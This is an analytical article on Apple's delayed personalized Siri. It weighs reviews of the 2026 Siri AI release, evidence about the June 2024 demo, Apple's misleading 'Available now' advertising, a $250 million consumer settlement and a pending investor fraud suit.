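Siri AI isn't available on the iPhone or iPad in the European Union. Apple (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open themselves to competitors. Apple said in June that Apple Watch owners there would get Siri AI, but the October notice quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) lists the watch among the excluded devices too, leaving only the Mac and the Vision Pro. By Apple's account, these gaps have nothing to do with reliability, but many people to whom Apple advertised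 the new Siri in 2024 still can't use it on their phones.

### What reviewers found

Most reviewers thought the new Siri worked. According to *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri* (Sparks, 2026), Stern, who had asked in 2025 where the smarter Siri was, spent a week with a test version in the summer of 2026 and judged it very good. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch, who had rarely used Siri for anything but timers and alarms, now used it repeatedly for complex requests and questions about what was on the screen.

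David Pogue tried 125 requests on the released version, ranging from "What's my driver's license number?", much like one of Peterson's examples, to "What are people waiting on me for?" In a follow-up, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), he summed up the result as "so much better than you think" and wrote that he had largely stopped opening apps. He also reported failures. His verdict is encouraging, but he chose the questions himself, and the verdict isn't a success rate that can be compared with Walker's 80 percent.

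The new Siri seems to be strongest at searching personal data. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) writes that she couldn't remember whether she had ever donated to an app called Blip. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. But she also relies on Siri for commands during long walks, and those had become "very hit or miss" since the update.

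Others had similar trouble with simple tasks. *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (Heer, 2026) called the new Siri "really capable" but complained that it took several seconds to pause audio. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) collected complaints from Reddit in November. One shopper asked for the remaining items on a grocery list and got only some of them, a bad kind of failure because the shopper didn't notice until getting home. Siri gave the same incomplete answer on every later try. Other users couldn't get Siri to turn on the lights or understand their accents. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so these complaints don't show how common the failures are.

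The new Siri can search years of email but struggles to pause a podcast, and V2's design may be part of the reason. Federighi wanted one architecture for the entire Siri experience. If simple commands now go through the same language models as hard questions, they could easily become slower and less predictable. Apple hasn't explained the slowness, so this is a guess.

Apple also released Siri AI to the public as a beta, its label for software it still considers unfinished, with limits on daily use (AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026)). Users can switch back to the old version, now called Siri Classic. Joswiak had said in 2025 that Apple held the features back because their error rate was unacceptable. The reviews suggest that the error rate has fallen a lot since then, but a beta with a fallback is also a lower bar than the one he and Federighi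 described.

Federighi's claim that nobody else automated devices reliably is harder to judge, partly because Apple controls what other companies' software can do on an iPhone. Federico Viticci of MacStories thought Siri AI's models were worse than the competition's and still preferred ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. But Siri won him over because it could act in and across apps in ways no outside assistant could. He attributed this to integrations that Apple doesn't share, so Siri's lead there is little evidence of who has the better technology.

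Even so, Viticci wrote in November that it had always been "a bit unclear what would work and what would break" inside apps. Apple had just given developers a preview of another expansion of Siri AI, two months after the release. He thought Apple could move that fast only if it now had a flexible system that becomes more useful as Apple gives it more tools. If he's right, that is some of the best evidence so far for Federighi's decision to abandon V1, which Apple had spent months trying to fix by adding App Intents.

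## Whether the 2024 Siri was real and fairly advertised

In the interview for The Wall Street Journal, Stern suggested that the new Siri "wasn't just vaporware", and Federighi agreed emphatically. He said Apple had filmed "real working software" with a real language model and real semantic search. Joswiak rejected what he called a "narrative" that it was only demoware, software that works just well enough for a demonstration.

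Apple's executives were mostly answering John Gruber, who had used the word "vaporware" in March. Their answer addresses only half of the complaint against Apple, because the company could have filmed working software in June 2024 and still misled the people who bought its phones that autumn.

### What existed in June 2024

Gruber first became suspicious because Apple's staff didn't demonstrate any of the personalized Siri features at the June 2024 press briefings, though they showed other Apple Intelligence features live, as he recalled in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy. In his March 2025 essay, *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino*, he rated announced features by how real they were, giving a 1 to those Apple's staff had demonstrated and a 0, his level for vaporware, to the personalized Siri. The segment about the mother's flight was "not a demo" but "a concept video", he wrote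 in a passage excerpted by 9to5Mac, an Apple news site. He added that some people at Apple "surely understood" that the company's story wasn't true, according to the extract in Willison (2025), *14th March 2025*.

The missing demonstration was not enough to support that conclusion. Apple might also have kept the feature from reporters because it existed but often failed.

Gruber had better evidence in June, after the interviews. In Daring Fireball's *Apple's Spin on the Personalized Siri Apple Intelligence Reset*, he pointed out that the keynote video cuts from the iPhone back to Kelsey Peterson at every step, so viewers never see her ask a question and then watch the answer arrive. He compared the result to a series of screenshots. He wrote that Apple's internal rules require a feature shown in a keynote to be real and possible to film in full in one take, even if the final edit has cuts.

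He had also spoken off the record to several people in Apple's software engineering group. None had seen a build of iOS with the feature before the keynote. They found this very strange, since they believed their teams would have had access to any such build.

Even so, Gruber was now willing to accept that Apple had some "working code" in June 2024, based on what Federighi and Joswiak had said and other things he had heard that week, though he couldn't verify it. He now thought the video had cuts at least partly because Siri took too long to answer requests to be filmed in a single take. If he's right, the video showed something real but made it look much faster than it was, which broke Apple's own rule.

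Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), written for investors suing Apple for fraud, collects further accounts, some of them from the press. These remain allegations. Bloomberg reported that Apple had only a barely working prototype when it gave the keynote. A former employee told The Information that the demonstrations had surprised members of the Siri team, who had never seen working versions. By this account, the only part Apple had successfully tested was the glowing ribbon around the screen when Siri is listening.

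The lawyers also have their own witness, a former senior engineer they call FE-1, who helped train and evaluate the language model for the new Siri from about September 2024 to February 2025. FE-1 reports learning that there had been no product in June, only a demonstration of what one might look like if the language model existed. This contradicts Federighi's claim of a "real large language model".

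It is also secondhand, since FE-1 joined the work three months after the keynote. FE-1's "Apple AI" can't mean Apple Intelligence as a whole, because FE-1 says it was first tested on a device in December 2024 or January 2025, and Apple had released the first Apple Intelligence features to the public in October 2024. FE-1 was probably describing a later model for Siri, in which case Apple could have filmed an earlier prototype that FE-1 never encountered.

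FE-1's firsthand testimony may be more damaging. Federighi said that V1 failed when people strayed from the "beaten path". But according to FE-1, the team was so far behind by that winter that it worked only on the features Apple had promoted at the keynote, and some of those worked one day and failed the next. If so, V1 was unreliable even on the beaten path six months after the keynote.

Most likely, a small group at Apple had a prototype that could sometimes produce the answers in the video, though slowly, and most of the engineers who would have to turn it into a product had never seen it. That fits Federighi's words, the odd editing and Bloomberg's report. It fits the story about the ribbon only if the former employee didn't know about the prototype. Apple could have helped its case by showing V1 to a reporter in June 2025, but as Pixel Envy noted, Federighi wasn't interested in demonstrating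 either version.

Apple changed its practice in June 2026, filming its demonstrations of Siri AI in single takes, though letting developers try the software was a much better check than any video.

### Two meanings of "vaporware"

Federighi treated vaporware as software that doesn't exist, but Gruber defined it in June as "promised but hasn't shipped". Michael Tsai, whom Gruber quoted, cited Wikipedia to show that the word is used for products that took too long to arrive after they were announced. The developer Russell Ivanovic said it made "zero difference" whether the software ran internally, because Apple had made ads for something that never shipped.

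By that definition, Federighi's answer was irrelevant, and the 2024 Siri was vaporware until Apple released Siri AI in September 2026. But the accusation is rather weak, because the definition would also cover the white iPhone 4, which shipped late.

Tsai also argued that the existence of working software didn't contradict anything Gruber had written. That seems too generous to Gruber. A "concept video," Gruber's term, depicts a product that a company imagines, but Federighi said Apple had filmed working software. Gruber and Federighi disagreed on this point, and Gruber moved toward Federighi's position.

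Nick Heer thought this was "a distinction without a difference" for users. He wrote in Pixel Envy that only a fuzzy boundary separates software that works for one filmed demonstration from software that works so badly that it might as well not exist. He suspected that Apple was putting its denial on the record for its legal defense and its shareholders.

Heer is right that the distinction makes no difference to users, since someone who bought a phone for the new Siri went without it either way. But it matters for judging Apple's honesty. The executives lied if they knew they had nothing, but made a bad forecast if they had a prototype and sincerely expected to finish it. By June 2025, Gruber himself was "quite certain" that they had believed they could ship the feature within the iOS 18 year, though his main reason was that announcing it otherwise would have been crazy.

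### The argument from keynote minutes

Federighi also thought critics had exaggerated how much of Apple's promise was missing. He estimated that the 2024 keynote lasted 100 minutes, that about 40 of those covered Apple Intelligence, including eight on Siri, and that Apple had failed to deliver what it showed in four. He told Stern that "you'd swear in retrospect" the entire event had been about Siri, when the undelivered parts made up 4 percent of it.

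The 4 percent is correct as a share of everything Apple presented that day, including material that had nothing to do with AI. The same four minutes were 10 percent of the time spent on Apple Intelligence and half of the time spent on Siri, which Stern had asked him about.

Minutes are a poor measure of a feature's importance. In a Morgan Stanley survey that the investors' lawyers cite, prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in an upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. They had good reason, because tools that rewrite emails are useful but other companies already offered them, and Apple pitched its own AI as knowing the user's personal context.

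Joswiak similarly argued that Apple had delivered more than 20 features, and therefore "almost everything that we promised". This is a fair answer to the claim that Apple Intelligence as a whole was fictitious, but it does little to defend the advertisements for the part that was missing.

### The advertisement and the website

In one of those advertisements, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of someone Ramsey met a month earlier. Siri finds the name, which requires personal context. According to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, the ad was one of three Apple Intelligence ads with Ramsey and ended with the words "More personal Siri".

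Joswiak told Stern that Apple had "one round" of the ad in October 2024. The investors' lawyers say it began on September 13, the day Apple started taking orders for the iPhone 16, and Apple withdrew it on March 7, 2025. Joswiak may have meant a particular television run, but "one round" in October understates how long the ad ran. It had been running for several months when Apple pulled it, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026). The September date also matters because it puts the ad at the start of iPhone 16 sales, when customers had no Apple Intelligence features.

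Apple's website advertised the new Siri as available when it wasn't. On September 20, the day the iPhone 16 went on sale, Apple put "Coming this fall" above images that included the new Siri finding flight details and book recommendations. On October 28, when it released the first Apple Intelligence features, it changed the words to "Available now" and kept the same images. Some other features in the images, such as the image generator, weren't available either.

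The National Advertising Division, which the American advertising industry set up to review whether ads are truthful, published its findings about this page on April 22, 2025. As the investors' lawyers quote them, the reviewers concluded that "Available now" reasonably conveyed that the updated Siri was available at the iPhone 16 launch, "which it was not". Apple added a notice in bold type beside each unreleased feature, saying that it was still in development. The reviewers did not rule on the Ramsey ad's claims about Siri because Apple promised to drop those claims permanently.

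Apple gave the reviewers demonstrations and other evidence that several features worked, but none for the new Siri. The investors' lawyers call this a tacit admission that Apple couldn't provide any. That inference is a stretch. Apple had already told the reviewers that the new Siri would be late and that it was correcting its materials, so it no longer had to defend a claim that the feature was available.

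Apple's best defense is that it had always promised a gradual rollout. On October 22, 2024, a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked Federighi where the smarter Siri was. "Coming," he said. "It's coming in waves." Apple's press release of October 28 also described the personalized features in the future tense. Some customers evidently understood that the rollout would be gradual. In the Morgan Stanley survey, about half of the iPhone owners who hadn't upgraded to an iPhone 16 said the delayed arrival of Apple Intelligence had affected their decision.

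So people who followed Apple's announcements could learn the schedule, but a shopper who looked at the website that day would have read "Available now", which was inaccurate regardless of what the press releases said. This part of Apple's marketing was misleading whatever existed in June 2024, and would have been even if V1 had shipped the following spring.

### What Apple agreed to pay iPhone buyers

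Peter Landsheft sued Apple in federal court in California in March 2025, arguing that buyers had overpaid for phones because of Siri features that weren't ready. In May 2026, the two sides made public a $250 million settlement, in which Apple admitted no wrongdoing. Apple told Reuters it had resolved claims about "the availability of two additional features" (quoted in Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). Three features are usually listed, but Apple's March 2025 announcement of the delay had also named only two, personal context and actions in apps, and left out onscreen awareness.

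The settlement covers about 37 million iPhones that people in the United States bought between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025. The basic payment is $25 per phone, but it can rise to $95 if few people file claims or fall if many do.

The plaintiffs' experts estimated that buyers had overpaid by $61.06 per phone. For 37 million phones, that comes to about $2.26 billion, so Apple is paying about 11 percent of the damages its opponents thought they could claim. At $25 each, $250 million would cover at most 10 million phones, or 27 percent of those eligible, even before the lawyers take their fees. Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026) puts those at an estimated $70 million. That would leave $180 million:

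| Payment per phone | Phones that $180 million would cover | Share of eligible phones |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 7.2 million | 19% |
| $61.06 | 2.9 million | 8% |
| $95 | 1.9 million | 5% |

In November 2026, the buyers' lawyers told the court that, judging by early claims, people would probably receive the full $61.06 "if not more". That is possible only if more than nine in ten eligible phones go unclaimed. Tsai thought that getting $25 back on an $800 phone would be little consolation, but he couldn't think of a good remedy. A longer return period wouldn't help much, because by then most people no longer have their old phone.

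The settlement was far below the estimated damages, which may reflect unusual legal uncertainty as well as any weakness in the case. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that the buyers' lawyers knew of no earlier case about a high-profile campaign of allegedly false advertising for AI. They would have had to show that customers relied on the claims about Siri, and to separate the value of a missing Siri feature from the rest of an iPhone's value. No court has decided whether Apple's advertising broke the law.

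The settlement isn't final. Miller (2026) reported in July, in *Apple's $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here's who gets paid*, that a judge had approved it, but the approval was only preliminary (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Judge Noël Wise granted it on July 17, over objections that some buyers deserved more. Buyers have until December 21, 2026, to file claims. The hearing on final approval is on February 24, 2027, and nobody will be paid before then.

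### What the investors would have to prove

The investors' suit, *National Pension Service v. Apple*, is also before Judge Wise and makes a more serious accusation. South Korea's public pension fund leads it on behalf of people who bought Apple stock between May 3, 2024, and May 1, 2025. The defendants include Apple, Tim Cook, Federighi and Peterson. The suit also concerns Apple's compliance with a court order about its App Store.

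The buyers' case was about what customers would have understood from the ads. The investors have to show that the executives knew their statements were false or were severely reckless in making them. The investors' lawyers allege in some places that Apple "barely had a functional prototype" and in others that it had no functional model at all. The first claim is probably closer to the truth, but Federighi could accept most of it and still maintain that he had expected to finish the software on time.

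The evidence of bad faith looks stronger for the winter of 2024–25 than for June 2024. FE-1 recalls that Apple's leaders, "definitely Federighi" and probably Cook, began trying the new Siri on their own devices around December 2024 or January 2025, and that the message then came down that Apple couldn't possibly release it in that state. On January 30, 2025, Cook told investors that the more capable Siri would be "coming over the next several months". Apple announced the delay five weeks later, and its stock fell 4.8 percent by the close of the next trading day.

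If FE-1 has the order of events right, Cook had reason to be more careful. But FE-1 gives only approximate dates and isn't sure that Cook was among the testers. The leaders could also have judged the software unfit for release in January and still hoped to fix it by spring, which is roughly what Federighi says happened.

The investors' lawyers mention the June 2025 keynote in their account of later events, but not the interviews that followed it. They couldn't have sued over those interviews, because the period they chose for the lawsuit ends on May 1, 2025.

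On February 25, 2026, Apple asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that two Siri features would take longer than expected, according to Reuters' *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026). A ruling against Apple on this request wouldn't establish what its executives knew, because at this stage a judge normally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to fraud. Both sides have finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's case page, *Apple, Inc*. As of early December 2026, Judge Wise doesn't appear to have ruled.
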